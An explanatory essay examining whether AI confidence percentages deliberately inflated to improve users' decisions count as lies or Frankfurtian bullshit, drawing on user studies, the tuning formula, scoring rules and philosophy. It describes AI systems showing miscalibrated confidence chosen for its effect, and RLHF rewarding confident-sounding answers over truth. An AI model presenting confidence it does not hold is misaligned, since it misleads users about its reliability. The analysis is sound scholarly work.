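# Are AI confidence numbers chosen for their effect lies or bullshit?

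## What do lying and bullshit mean, and why ask about a confidence number?

An AI system that gives advice often shows a confidence number, a percentage that stands for how likely the advice is to be right. Suppose a system helps people decide whether a painting is Renaissance or Baroque. For one canvas it recommends Baroque and calculates a 70% chance that this is correct, but its designers have made it show 86%. They found that people who see 86% in such cases end up with more correct answers than people who see 70%, so they fitted a formula to records of how people take advice, and the formula turns every 70 into an 86.

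The two figures are an illustration, but researchers have tested the practice. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) had online workers answer questions about paintings, city photographs, possibly sarcastic comments and people's incomes, first alone and then after seeing advice with a marker showing its confidence. The "AI" advice was the average of earlier participants' answers, standing in for a trained model. On nearly all of the four tasks, people's final answers improved more when the marker exaggerated the confidence. The researchers agree that the AI in their experiments "can mislead the user", and they do not offer the method for practical use. They leave open what kind of misleading it is.

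The 86% might be a lie, or it might be bullshit. In *On Bullshit* (2005), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt uses that word for speech from someone who does not care whether what they say is true.

### Confidence and calibration

In the example, 70% is the system's internal estimate, the probability of being right that it computes before showing the user anything, and 86% is the displayed number. A plain report shows the internal estimate unchanged, while a tuned display, like the one for the paintings, raises or lowers it by a formula fitted to improve people's decisions. Outcome-optimized confidence is a displayed number that designers choose for its effect on people's decisions, giving no weight to its accuracy.

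Estimates are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that about 70% of the answers given a 70% estimate are right, and likewise for every other value. Suppose the painting adviser gives 200 answers, 100 with an internal estimate of 70% and 100 with an estimate of 90%. If 70 of the first hundred and 90 of the second are right, the estimates are calibrated. The tuned display turns 70 into 86 and 90 into 96, so the user sees a hundred answers marked 86%, of which 70 are right, and another hundred marked 96%, of which 90 are right. The gaps between the displayed confidence and the share of right answers are 16 points and 6 points, 11 on average. Researchers call that average the expected calibration error, and zero is perfect. The unmodified advice that Vodrahalli and colleagues used had an error of 0.074, or about seven points, which they count as roughly calibrated.

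Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. If an AI gives 86% confidence that a painting is Baroque, finding out whether it is cannot prove that 86% was the wrong figure. Calibration also differs from accuracy. An adviser who is right 70% of the time and writes 70% beside every answer is calibrated, but the numbers don't help the user tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

A confidence number that describes an AI less accurately can help its user more, which gives people a reason to show something other than the calibrated number. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a preprint, points out that a probability from an AI is both a statement about the model and an intervention on the person who reads it. In its experiment, some 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed the immature kind that can be a sign of cancer, and practised with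 a neural network that was right 94% of the time. One group saw the network's original probabilities, which were far too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw a calibrated version, and a third saw only the network's verdicts. Afterwards everyone worked without the AI. Only the group that had seen the overcautious numbers had become better calibrated themselves. Their error score fell from about 0.063 to 0.041, while the other two groups' scores barely changed. Nobody chose the cautious numbers in order to teach with them, since they came from training the network on human judgments, so this is not a case of misleading anyone.

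*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, a review of June 2026, cites two sets of user studies, one by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which better-calibrated scores were not reliably more helpful. It relays the explanation that a person who knows things the model does not, such as a doctor who has talked to the patient, needs confidence scores that take the person's own confidence into account, which calibrating the model on its own data cannot provide. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports that people made better decisions when an already calibrated model was given a further correction based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. So designers can have a decent reason to depart from the plain report, and anyone who calls that dishonest has to address the reason.

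### The usual definition of a lie

Philosophers have not settled on one definition of lying. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the most widely accepted one, which it presents as the traditional definition. Roughly, to lie is to make a statement to another person that you believe is false, intending that person to believe it is true.

Confidence numbers easily meet the conditions about statement and addressee. A statement requires conventional signs, such as Morse code or smoke signals, so a percentage on a screen counts. A faked limp doesn't use conventional signs, so it is deceptive but not a lie. The addressee can be the general public, as with a false advertisement. A person can also lie to others through a machine, for instance by typing false answers into a cash machine. Designers could therefore lie to users through a display,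 whether or not the system itself can lie.

The traditional definition of lying requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false, whether or not it is. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false, but the comrade is there. On the traditional definition, the prisoner has still lied. Someone who says in good faith that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and is wrong, has not lied. The same goes for percentages. If the designers of the painting adviser believe that 70% is the right figure but show 86% so that users will believe it, they have made a deliberate false report, even if 86% later turns out to be more accurate.

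Some philosophers loosen this condition. Thomas Carson thinks it is enough that the speaker does not believe the statement, and Seana Shiffrin holds that people lie when they assert something without qualification while having no view on whether it is true. If they are right, much of what Frankfurt wanted to distinguish from lying is lying.

The definition also requires that the speaker intend to be believed. The attempt need not succeed, so a lie that fails is still a lie. True statements made to mislead are not lies under this definition. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, which is true, but she was out with him the night before. Mary deceives, or tries to, without lying. A system that displayed its honest 70% in large, reassuring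 green type would be doing something similar.

Many philosophers deny that lying requires an intention to deceive. They give the example of a frightened witness who testifies falsely in court to save his life. He has no wish to be believed, yet he still seems to be lying. This dispute matters for the 86%. The designers want people to choose correctly between Renaissance and Baroque, but it is much harder to tell from what they did whether they also want people to believe the figure, or would be content with any figure that had the same effect.

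### Frankfurt's account of bullshit

Frankfurt first published his analysis as an essay in the literary journal *Raritan* in 1986. The 2005 book is the same essay, and according to Prusak (2025), in *The Ethics of Deception*, it has sold more than a million copies.

Frankfurt's first example is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about how divine guidance helped the Founding Fathers make a new beginning for mankind. The orator would be lying only if he meant to make his audience believe things about the Founders that he thought were false. He has no such intention, and does not much care what they believe about the Founders. He talks about history so that they will think of him as a patriot with deep feelings about his country.

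A second example shows the indifference more clearly. Fania Pascal, who knew Ludwig Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s, recalled telling him after a tonsil operation that she felt like a dog that had been run over. He was disgusted, and answered that she didn't know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt finds the reaction absurdly intolerant, if it happened that way. Pascal had not lied, because she really did feel bad, and she had not made a careless slip either. But Frankfurt thinks Wittgenstein was objecting that she offered a description without trying to get it right. Frankfurt takes this "indifference to how things really are" to be the essence of bullshit.

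So bullshit need not be false. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing and is defective because of how it was made. It need not be sloppy either. Advertising, public relations and politics employ people who use market research, opinion polls and psychological tests to get every word exactly right, and Frankfurt counts their work among the classic examples of bullshit. A confidence number tuned on thousands of recorded human responses would be made with similar care. That care would neither rule out bullshit nor prove it, since careful people also make honest things.

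Lying and bullshit differ in what the speaker pays attention to. A liar has to think he knows the truth, and he shapes his falsehood around it. He and the truth-teller are, in Frankfurt's phrase, "playing on opposite sides, so to speak, in the same game". The bullshitter picks out his statements, or makes them up, to suit his purpose, without regard to whether they are true. In *Bullshit Assertion*, Kotzee (2019) describes the liar as giving wrong information and the bullshitter as only pretending to give information.

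That pretence is the other half of Frankfurt's account. The bullshitter may not want to deceive his listeners about the facts, or about his opinion of them. But they think he is trying to report how things are, and he hides that he has no interest in doing so. Frankfurt uses this pretence to separate bullshit from the "bull session", where friends try out opinions on sex or religion that they may not hold. Nobody there is pretending, because everyone knows the opinions may not be sincere.

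Maes and Schaubroeck, in *Different Kinds and Aspects of Bullshit*, doubt that hiding one's indifference to the truth is essential to bullshit. They imagine a politician who tires of the fakery and starts talking with open indifference to the truth. The audience would shout "Bullshit!" even louder, yet the word would no longer apply on Frankfurt's account. The objection is fair as a point about ordinary usage. It also matters for confidence displays, because a company could print a notice that it adjusts its confidence numbers to help people decide. An honest notice would remove the concealment, one of Frankfurt's two ingredients, but the numbers may still be bullshit on his critics' view.

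The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen criticized a different kind of bullshit, academic prose so obscure that nobody can make it clear. Its writers may be perfectly sincere. Maes and Schaubroeck describe a test in which such prose stays exactly as plausible if one adds or removes a "not". Adding a "not" to "There is an 86% chance that this painting is Baroque" changes the claim completely, so Cohen's kind of bullshit is not at issue here.

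### What the user takes the number to be

Both charges depend on how people read the figure. The working assumption is that users take it as the system's own estimate of its chance of being right. If they did not, there would be little to accuse anyone of. When a servant tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home", and both know this means she does not want company, many philosophers say he is speaking in a sort of code, not lying. Similarly, if every user knew that the painting adviser showed 86 whenever its estimate was 70, they could convert the number back, and 86 would be an odd way of writing 70. The tuned display would then probably become less effective.

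*Learning to Trust* (2026) finds that people have a substantial capacity to adapt to an AI's confidence signals through trial and reward. Someone who consults the same system every day, and finds out each time whether it was right, may come to discount its 86% without ever hearing about a formula. Participants in the experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues could not do this because they got no feedback on individual questions, and the researchers list this kind of adaptation among the things they did not study. The assumption is therefore safest for occasional users and people who rarely learn how their decisions turned out, and weaker for someone like a radiologist in her third year with the same software.

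Where the assumption holds, a confidence number is worth asking about because it is hard to classify under Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. Frankfurt points out that a man who lies about the money in his pocket gives people two false beliefs, one about the pocket and one about his own mind. Bullshit need not create either belief, and misleads people only about what the speaker is doing. These are easy to tell apart when the subject is money in a pocket, but a confidence number is supposed to be the adviser's own estimate. A designer who replaces that estimate with a more useful figure misstates what the number is about, which looks like lying. But the designer chooses the figure because it works, whatever the estimate was, which looks like bullshit.

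Is the 86% a lie or bullshit, and which would be worse? Frankfurt thought bullshit was a greater enemy of the truth than lying, contrary to most people's instincts.

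## How does a system come to show a number chosen for its effect?

A painting adviser that turns 70% into 86% needs a rule for doing so. Vodrahalli and colleagues got theirs by recording how people respond to advice, training a model to predict those responses, and searching for the display that led to the best predicted answers. They had reason to look for one, because people would have done better on the painting task by copying the advice. The advice was right about 90% of the time, while people picked the right period 63.7% of the time when working alone and 75.5% after seeing the advice.

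### A model of how people take advice

Each participant answered 32 either-or questions by moving a pointer along a scale, with one answer at each end and "unsure" in the middle. The advice then appeared as a marker on the same scale, and the participant could move the pointer again. Pay went up with confidence in right answers and down with confidence in wrong ones. Participants knew that the advice was right about 80% of the time.

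This gave the researchers nearly 7,900 records of an answer before and after advice. In about half of them, the person left the pointer roughly where it was. The researchers therefore built a two-stage model that predicts whether a person reacts to the advice at all and, if so, how far they move the pointer.

Each stage has its own small neural network. Both networks take the same twelve inputs, including the person's first answer, the confidence of the advice, whether the two agree, and the person's age, sex and education. On test data, the second-stage network accounted for 73% of the variation in how far people moved from their first answer. The personal details are used only to fit the model, and the finished display works the same way for everyone.

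Confident advice moves people more than hesitant advice does. *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that people changed their answers far more often when the advice came with 80 to 90% confidence than with 60 to 70%. The model it describes also predicts that people react most often when the advice is confident and wrong. Most people were right on their own, so wrong advice usually contradicts them, while right advice usually confirms what they already think.

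### The formula

The calculation starts from odds. An estimate of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33, and A is the natural logarithm of the odds, here 0.85. A is negative if the estimate favours the other answer and zero if the adviser is undecided. The displayed number is then

g(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−sign(A) · (α|A| + β)))

where α and β are two numbers, neither below zero, that the designers fit to data. |A| is A without its sign, so it measures how strong the estimate is whichever answer it favours. The formula multiplies this strength by α, adds β, puts the sign back so that the recommended answer never changes, and converts the result to a probability. With α = 1 and β = 0 it returns the estimate unchanged.

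The 86% comes from setting both α and β to 1, values chosen only as an illustration. Adding 1 to the logarithm of the odds multiplies the odds by about 2.72, so an estimate of 70% (odds of 2.33) becomes 86% (odds of 6.34). Likewise, 60% becomes 80%, 80% becomes 92% and 90% becomes 96%. An estimate just above 50% becomes 73%, so the user never sees a figure between 50% and 73% and cannot tell when the adviser is nearly undecided. The formula that the researchers fitted had a large jump of the same kind, which they take as a sign that advice does not help people until it reaches a certain level of confidence.

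With α = 2 and β = 0, an estimate of 50% stays at 50%, 60% becomes 69% and 90% becomes 99%. With α = 0.5 and β = 0, 90% becomes 75%. The formula can therefore understate confidence as well as exaggerate it, although the fitting in the study produced exaggeration. Stanford HAI gives the example of users seeing 80% when the original estimate was 70%.

### What the fitting rewards

The researchers hold the model of human behaviour fixed and choose the α and β that give the predicted final answers the lowest average loss. The loss on one question is the negative logarithm of the probability the person finally assigns to the right answer. Someone who finishes 90% sure of the right answer has a loss of 0.11, someone 50% sure 0.69, and someone 90% sure of the wrong answer 2.30. Since people don't always react, the calculation averages the losses from their first and revised answers, weighted by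 the predicted chance that they react.

An invented example shows how this can favour exaggeration. A user leans 60% towards Renaissance, and the adviser's estimate is 70% for Baroque. If the screen shows 70%, there is a 40% chance that she reacts and ends up 55% sure of Baroque. If it shows 86%, there is a 60% chance that she reacts and ends up 75% sure. The exaggeration cuts her expected loss from 0.79 to 0.54 when the painting is Baroque, but raises it from 0.63 to 1.04 when it is Renaissance. Baroque is right in 70% of such cases, so the exaggeration lowers the average loss from 0.74 to 0.69, and the fitting selects 86%. If Baroque were right in only 60% of them, the exaggeration would raise the average loss from 0.72 to 0.74, and the fitting would select 70%.

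The calculation uses the right answers to the questions and the internal estimate, which is the formula's starting point. But no term compares the displayed number with the estimate. If 86% and 70% led to equally good final answers, the fitting could produce either. If 99% led to better ones, it would produce 99%. Whether that amounts to indifference to the truth is open to dispute.

Designers can use much the same arithmetic to make a number more accurate. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* corrected its overcautious neural network with a formula that matches the one above when β is zero. Fitting the formula to how often the cells really were of the cancerous kind cut the network's calibration error, on a squared scale, from 0.036 to 0.005. Correcting a number therefore differs from tuning it for effect in what the designers fit the formula to, which users can't see on the screen.

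Vodrahalli and colleagues also work out an idealized case in which the designers know exactly how a person will respond. Suppose someone follows advice only when the adviser's confidence exceeds her own by more than ten points. If she is 70% sure, she ignores an adviser that shows 75%, even if following it would serve her better. The best display is the smallest exaggeration that gets her to follow, a little over 80%. When the adviser is nearly undecided, exaggeration does more harm than good, so it is best to show the estimate unchanged. For people who misjudge their own answers, the best display can also be lower than the estimate.

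This ideal calculation has to start from a calibrated estimate. The researchers explain in their appendix that without one, designers don't know how likely the advice is to be right, so they can't work out how much to exaggerate the AI's confidence. A designer whose AI is badly calibrated therefore has to calibrate it first and then distort the result.

### How well the tuned number worked

For the test, the researchers recruited 50 new people in the United States for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the modified advice, so about 25 people saw each version. Stanford HAI reports that the modified advice improved accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the task.

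The gains were larger for paintings and cities, where the advice was right 90% and 87% of the time, than for sarcasm and incomes, where it was right 78% of the time. The researchers had expected this because their simulations predicted that the modified display would produce a gain of 3.1 points when the advice was right 85% of the time, 1.9 points at 79% and 0.7 points at 75%. Exaggeration makes people follow an adviser more, so it helps to the extent that the adviser is more accurate than they are.

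The researchers then tested the formula fitted on Americans with new participants in the United Kingdom, 50 for each of two tasks. Overall, final accuracy was 5.2 points higher than with unmodified advice, with gains of 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. This is good evidence that the effect does not depend on one group of people. But the advice was more accurate on these two tasks than on the other two, so the gain across all four would probably be smaller.

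Vodrahalli and colleagues describe the modified number as a nudge. They suggest that people are not good at intuitive probability, so someone who reads 0.7 may not fully take in what it means, and a higher figure may help them absorb it. They caution that the method requires an accurate model of how people behave, that they tested no experts such as clinicians, and that the advice was generally better than the recipients' own judgment.

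Zou told Stanford HAI that an overconfident AI could lead people into mistakes, but that such errors are inevitable because a fallible human makes the final decision. This is a weak defence, because the exaggerated number also causes errors that the plain number would not have caused. A better defence is that exaggeration prevents more errors than it causes, which is true only while the AI's advice is good enough.

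### Four displays

The table compares three of the things designers can do with an internal estimate, using α = β = 1 for the tuned display.

| Internal estimate | just above 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain report | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Tuned display | 73% | 80% | 86% | 92% | 96% |
| Flat display | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

A plain report gives the estimate accurately, but the estimate itself may be poor. The overcautious probabilities that helped novices judge blood cells were plain reports from a badly calibrated network. A tuned display distorts the estimates but keeps their order, so a higher number still means a higher estimate. A flat display shows the same persuasive number every time, so the user can't tell which answers are doubtful. The formula can also produce a flat display, since setting α to 0 and β to 2.94 turns every estimate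 into 95%.

Vodrahalli and colleagues tested flat displays in a smaller experiment with 100 people and the painting task. Some people saw the original advice, some saw the tuned version, and others saw a flat display, whose marker always stood either 95% of the way or halfway from the middle of the scale to the end. After adjusting for people's first answers, the researchers found that accuracy rose by 19.0 points with the original advice, 28.5 with the tuned display, 29.1 with the high flat display and 26.5 with the halfway one. Without the adjustment, accuracy rose by 10 points with the original advice, 13 with the tuned display and 11 with the high flat display. The researchers preferred the tuned display because it got more people to react.

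With about 25 people per version, the experiment is too small to rank the displays. But it suggests that much of the benefit on paintings came from urging people to follow an adviser that was right nine times in ten, and little came from showing which paintings it was more confident about. A designer could defend a flat 95% as nearly calibrated, since it is only five points above the adviser's 90% accuracy. But because the number is the same for every painting, a user couldn't use it to judge which answers are more likely to be wrong.

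The fourth display, the deliberate false report, has no row in the table because it is defined by the reason for showing the number. On screen, it may look exactly like the tuned display. A deliberate false report can also understate confidence. A company that wanted users to ignore a correct recommendation could show 55% when the estimate was 90%.

### What later experiments found

Exaggerated confidence looks less useful in studies from 2025 and 2026 than it did in 2022, mainly because the newer studies follow people for longer or give them an adviser that is often wrong.

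In *Learning to Trust*, 200 people watched one-second animations of coloured dots and judged whether an AI had correctly picked the colour with the most dots. They saw the AI's answer and its confidence, which was the only useful clue because the colours had equal numbers of dots. After each of 50 rounds, they found out whether they had judged correctly. In the first ten rounds, participants with an overconfident AI judged 55% correctly and accepted 62% of its wrong answers. In the last ten, they judged 87% correctly and accepted 19% of its wrong answers, about as good as the group whose AI was not overconfident.

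The researchers model this learning as a correction on the same log-odds scale as the tuning formula. Each person's reading of a confidence figure is b + w × (log-odds of the figure), and after every round b and w shift a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. Someone facing the tuned display with α = β = 1 would need to learn b = −1 and w = 1, which turns 86% back into 70% and removes the display's advantage. With a flat display, feedback can teach a user how often the adviser is right, but the user can never recover the separate estimates.

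Learning was easier in this experiment than it would be in most jobs, because feedback was immediate and the confidence figures separated right from wrong so cleanly that an ideal observer would have scored 97%. In ordinary use, the effect of a tuned number would probably fade more slowly.

A number can also affect people after the advice has stopped. The loss that Vodrahalli and colleagues minimized counts only the answer a person gives with the advice on the screen. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* examines what happens afterward, and suggests why only the overcautious numbers helped. The network was so accurate that its calibrated version gave probabilities of at most 10% or at least 90% for more than four in five images, so it offered overconfident novices no example of caution. People who saw the more cautious numbers became more cautious in general, but not noticeably better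 at telling which cells were hard to judge. The researchers point out that the best display for joint decisions may be the opposite of the best one for learning. They add that their result does not justify covertly misreporting an AI's uncertainty, and that designers should keep the calibrated probability available and be open about any adjusted signal.

The most negative result comes from *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a user study by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI-26. In it, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on half the puzzles. Accuracy rose by 20 points when the label fitted the advice (high confidence on right advice or low confidence on wrong advice) and by about 2 when it did not.

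Misleading labels made people worse at judging both wrong and correct advice. An index of automation bias, the tendency to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, was 0.46 with misleading labels and 0.14 with fitting ones. An index of conservatism bias, the tendency to stick to a wrong answer against correct advice, was 6.29 with misleading labels and 0.54 with fitting ones. People also rated highly confident advice as more useful than less confident advice, and this difference in ratings was larger than the difference between fitting and misleading labels.

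Fregosi and colleagues present this as a warning about the 2022 method. They allow that exaggeration may be a useful nudge in simple settings, but think it can spoil decisions when users cannot see the mismatch. The warning is reasonable, but the experiment did not test a tuned display. A tuned display raises every estimate by the same rule, so if the estimates are any good, right answers will still tend to carry higher numbers than wrong ones. The misleading labels in the puzzles instead showed high confidence on errors and low confidence on correct advice. That is closer to a condition in *Learning to Trust* where the AI was more likely to be wrong when its confidence was higher, and where 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern even with feedback. Fregosi and colleagues also acknowledge that the puzzles with misleading labels may simply have been harder, since everyone got the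 same puzzles in the same order.

In the puzzle study, highly confident wrong advice drew people away from right answers, and any upward tuning of an AI's displayed confidence makes its wrong advice look more confident too. Users may still benefit overall if the AI is wrong one time in ten. The AI in the study was wrong half the time, and at that rate a general increase in its confidence would probably have hurt them.

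A system can also adjust a number to account for how people perceive probabilities. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* uses a formula from prospect theory, w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), for how likely an event feels to someone who reads the probability p. With γ = 0.71, which earlier researchers estimated for Americans, a stated 90% feels like 79%. The display applies the formula in reverse, so it shows an estimate of 79% as 90%.

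The researchers tested it on rain forecasts, with 30 people per version of the display, and on loan approvals, with 35 per version. Calibrating the model alone made little difference to how closely people's decisions followed its predictions. Adding the prospect-theory correction to the calibrated model gave the closest match in both settings, but people's stated trust in the model did not change. The researchers measured how closely decisions followed the predictions, not how many decisions were right.

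In 2022, Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted a formula to show whatever numbers led to good final answers. The prospect-theory correction instead shows 90% when the system estimates about 80%, so that the reader will understand it as about 80%.

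## Is a number chosen for its effect indifferent to the truth?

The people who fitted the painting display wanted users to name the right period, and every number they showed started out as an estimate of the adviser's chance of being right, so it sounds odd to call them indifferent to the truth. But nothing in their calculation required the displayed number to match that estimate, so saying they were concerned for the truth sounds just as odd. Both reactions make sense, because people can mean different things by concern for the truth of a number.

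### Three kinds of concern

A number chosen for its effect can still follow the estimate, going up when the system is surer and down when it is less sure. The person choosing it can also give weight to accuracy, so that between two numbers with the same effect she would pick the one closer to the system's real chance of being right. She can also care whether the user ends up with the correct period for the painting.

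A number can follow the truth even if it was not chosen to be accurate. Imagine a railway company that keeps a station clock two minutes fast so that passengers hurry and catch their trains. The clock still follows the real time, and the tuned display is like this clock. The flat display is like a stopped clock, which does not follow the time at all, even if a stationmaster stopped it at one minute to departure for the same reason.

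| Display | Does the number follow the estimate? | Does its accuracy count in choosing it? | Does the chooser care whether the decision is right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain report | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Tuned display | Yes | No | Yes |
| Flat display | No | No | Depends on the reason for it |
| Deliberate false report | Sometimes | Yes, as something to avoid | Depends on the reason for it |

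A company might publish plain estimates only because a regulator demands them, without caring what users do next. The designer of a flat 95% may want people to follow a good adviser, or may want to sell them the paintings. A deliberate false report still depends on the accurate figure. Someone who shows 55% to steer users away from a correct answer has to know that 90% is the right figure, and she picks 55% because it is far enough below.

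Someone can also show a number that differs from the estimate and still care about accuracy. The designers of the prospect-theory display, for example, raise the figure so that the reader will end up with the accurate one.

Some flat displays contain no numbers. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a language model that reports 70% confidence on 50 trivia questions and gets 35 of them right, so its estimates are perfectly calibrated. But it words every reply as "The answer is X", so its users see the same certainty each time and are wrong in 30% of the cases where they trust it.

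*Machine Bullshit* (2025) uses a Bullshit Index to measure language models' indifference to the truth. Any such measure requires a choice about which kind of concern for the truth to look for. That choice makes little difference for most displays, but it determines whether the tuned display counts as indifferent.

### Optimizing is not the fault

The tuned number comes out of an optimization, and DeVilling blames what the optimization rewards rather than the optimizing itself. Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model towards answers that people rate highly. According to DeVilling, raters prefer confident and complete answers to hedged ones, so the training gives truth no weight. DeVilling calls this "structural indifference" and wants developers to put evidence back into the reward.

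For confidence numbers, such a reward has existed since 1950. The Brier score compares a stated probability with what actually happened and charges the squared difference. If the screen shows a probability r that a painting is Baroque, the cost is (1 − r)² when it is Baroque and r² when it is not. Suppose the true chance is 70%. Showing 70% costs 0.09 seven times in ten and 0.49 three times in ten, which averages 0.210. Showing 86% costs only 0.02 when the painting is Baroque, but 0.74 when it is Renaissance, and the average is 0.236. (The tuning formula's unrounded figure is 86.4%, which costs 0.237.)

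The same holds for any true chance p. The average cost of showing r is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which rearranges to

p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The designer cannot change p(1 − p), which comes from the uncertainty of the question. The other part, (r − p)², is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise. A designer who wants the lowest total will therefore show the true chance. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

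Many reasonable-looking scores don't make the true chance the best number to show. If the designers penalized the plain difference between the number shown and the outcome instead of its square, then for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty would be 0.42 for showing 70%, 0.36 for 86% and 0.30 for 100%. To minimize the penalty, they would claim certainty for every answer that was more likely right than wrong.

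A designer can choose a confidence number entirely for its effect and still end up with the honest one, even if she doesn't care about the truth. If her bonus depends on the Brier score, wanting the money is enough to lead her to the honest figure.

Vodrahalli and colleagues minimized logarithmic loss, which is also a proper scoring rule, but they applied it to the user's final answer. If they had applied it to the displayed number instead, the average loss at a true chance of 70% would have been 0.61 for showing 70% and 0.70 for showing 86%, so the fitting would have left the estimate unchanged.

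Designers could grade a confidence number on both its accuracy and the user's loss. In the invented example of the user who leans towards Renaissance, showing 86% instead of 70% cuts her average loss from 0.74 to 0.69 but raises the number's squared error from 0.210 to 0.236. If the designers add the two, the total is about 0.95 for showing 70% and 0.92 for showing 86%, so they still exaggerate. If they count the squared error three times, the totals are about 1.37 and 1.40, so they show 70%. They switch to 70% when they weight accuracy more than about twice as heavily as the user's loss. Outcome-optimized confidence gives accuracy no weight, but a designer who gives it some weight can still end up showing 86%.

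### What guides the speaker

Frankfurt defines bullshit by the speaker's motive, so a person can tell the truth, or put effort into what he says, and still be bullshitting. According to *The Wrong of Bullshit* (2023), an article in *Social Epistemology*, Frankfurt gave his most developed definition twenty years after the original essay. It adds that the bullshitter hides his indifference to the truth in order to manipulate his audience. His interest in results overwhelms any interest in the truth.

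By this test the tuned number looks like bullshit. The screen presents 86% as a probability, but the designers picked it for its effect on what people do. The user doesn't know this, and the number would probably work less well if she did.

The designers are unusual bullshitters because they want people to give correct answers, whereas the Fourth of July orator wants people to admire him and an advertiser wants to sell things. A defender could say that the designers serve the truth better than someone who shows an honest 70% and sees people ignore good advice as a result.

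But the defender is talking about the truth of a different statement. A person can care a great deal about whether a painting is Baroque without caring how likely the adviser is to be right about it. A doctor might tell her patients that a treatment works nine times in ten because patients who hear this take their pills. She cares about their health, and the pills may help them, but she has not tried to get the figure right. Users take a confidence number as a claim about the adviser's chances of being right, so caring about the paintings isn't the same as caring whether that claim is true, though it can supply an excuse.

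*The Wrong of Bullshit* gives an example that supports separating whether a claim is bullshit from whether it can be excused. A father who thinks nobody can know whether there is an afterlife tells his daughter about one to comfort her after her dog dies. For the moment he does not care whether what he says is true, and he hides this from her so that the comfort will work. He is therefore a bullshitter by Frankfurt's definition, yet few people would say he did wrong. Someone could likewise call the 86% bullshit and still defend it.

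Frankfurt's test is harder to apply when the designers give accuracy some weight. He says the truth of a bullshitter's statements is of "no central interest" to him, which is a weaker condition than no interest at all. Designers who added the number's squared error to the user's loss would have had some interest in accuracy and would still have shown 86%. Frankfurt doesn't say how much interest in the truth is enough to keep a statement from being bullshit, and it is hard to see how he could.

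It is also unclear whether the test applies to the formula or to each number. Cardiff University's *Bullshit You Can Believe In* raises this problem about fake news. Campaigners may care only about winning people over, but not every false story they put out has to be bullshit, because they may believe some and be lying in others. Some settings of the tuning formula exaggerate an estimate of 60% but leave 50% alone. The 50% is accurate, but the designers would have changed it if that had helped. Since Frankfurt allows that bullshit can be true, the 50% is probably as much bullshit on his view as the exaggerated figures, though many people would find that hard to accept of an accurate figure.

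### Bullshit that follows the truth

Others think it is a mistake to look for the speaker's motive. Cova (2024), in *What's Wrong with Bullshit*, begins with the comedian Sebastian Marx, who once worked as a waiter in France. The menu there described a dish of fish and potatoes as a "tasty fisherman's hodgepodge on a bed of finely crushed puree". Cova counts the name as plain bullshit, but whoever wrote it was not indifferent to the truth. The writer had to know what was on the plate, and would never have given that name to venison. Similarly, a student who spent two months typing survey answers into a spreadsheet writes on her CV that she was responsible for "data management, integration and integrity", choosing her words carefully so that nobody can accuse her of lying.

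A tuned number depends on the estimate much as the name on a menu depends on the dish. If Cova is right about menus, the fact that an estimate of 90% is always displayed as a higher number than an estimate of 80% doesn't mean the tuned display isn't bullshit.

Frankfurt's defenders can reply that the menu writer doesn't care about truth for its own sake, only about avoiding complaints. Cova objects that this standard would count too many people as bullshitters. A student who gives correct exam answers only to get a good grade would be bullshitting. So would a scientist who checks his evidence carefully because he wants a Nobel Prize and knows his theory has to be true to win one. Most liars would be bullshitters too, because hardly anyone who lies cares about the truth for its own sake. These are good objections, and they apply equally to the designer who reports honestly to earn her bonus.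 So when we ask whether accuracy matters to someone, we should accept any reason it matters, including a selfish one.

Cova's own definition concerns the statement, not the speaker's state of mind. A claim is bullshit if it seems to make an interesting contribution to some inquiry but turns out, on closer inspection, to make a much less interesting one. The inspection must be easy for a non-specialist who understands the terms and has ordinary knowledge. It consists of asking what the claim really means and looking up whatever is readily available. A bold hypothesis that takes a colleague years of work to disprove is therefore not bullshit.

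The flat 95% fits this well. It appears to show how far to trust the advice on this painting, but after a dozen paintings the user can see that it carries no information about any one of them. The tuned display gives mixed results. With α = β = 1, the user sees 73% when the adviser has almost no idea, so advice that looks useful is little better than a coin toss. At the other end, 96% stands for an estimate of 90%, which is still strong advice after the correction. The same formula would then produce bullshit at the bottom of the scale and mild flattery at the top. Grading the damage this way seems sensible, but it is strange to classify one display with one purpose in two different ways.

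The requirement that inspection be easy causes a worse problem. A diner can ask the waiter what the fisherman's hodgepodge is, but the user of the tuned display cannot see the 70% behind the 86% or work it out by thinking harder. She would need a record of many answers marked 86% and how many were right. If the company publishes that record, she can discover the exaggeration in a minute, and the 86% looks like bullshit. If the company keeps the record secret, no simple inquiry will reveal the exaggeration, and by Cova's definition the 86% is no longer clearly bullshit. Classifying a well-hidden exaggeration as simply a falsehood would make the definition least useful for the numbers that people most need to classify.

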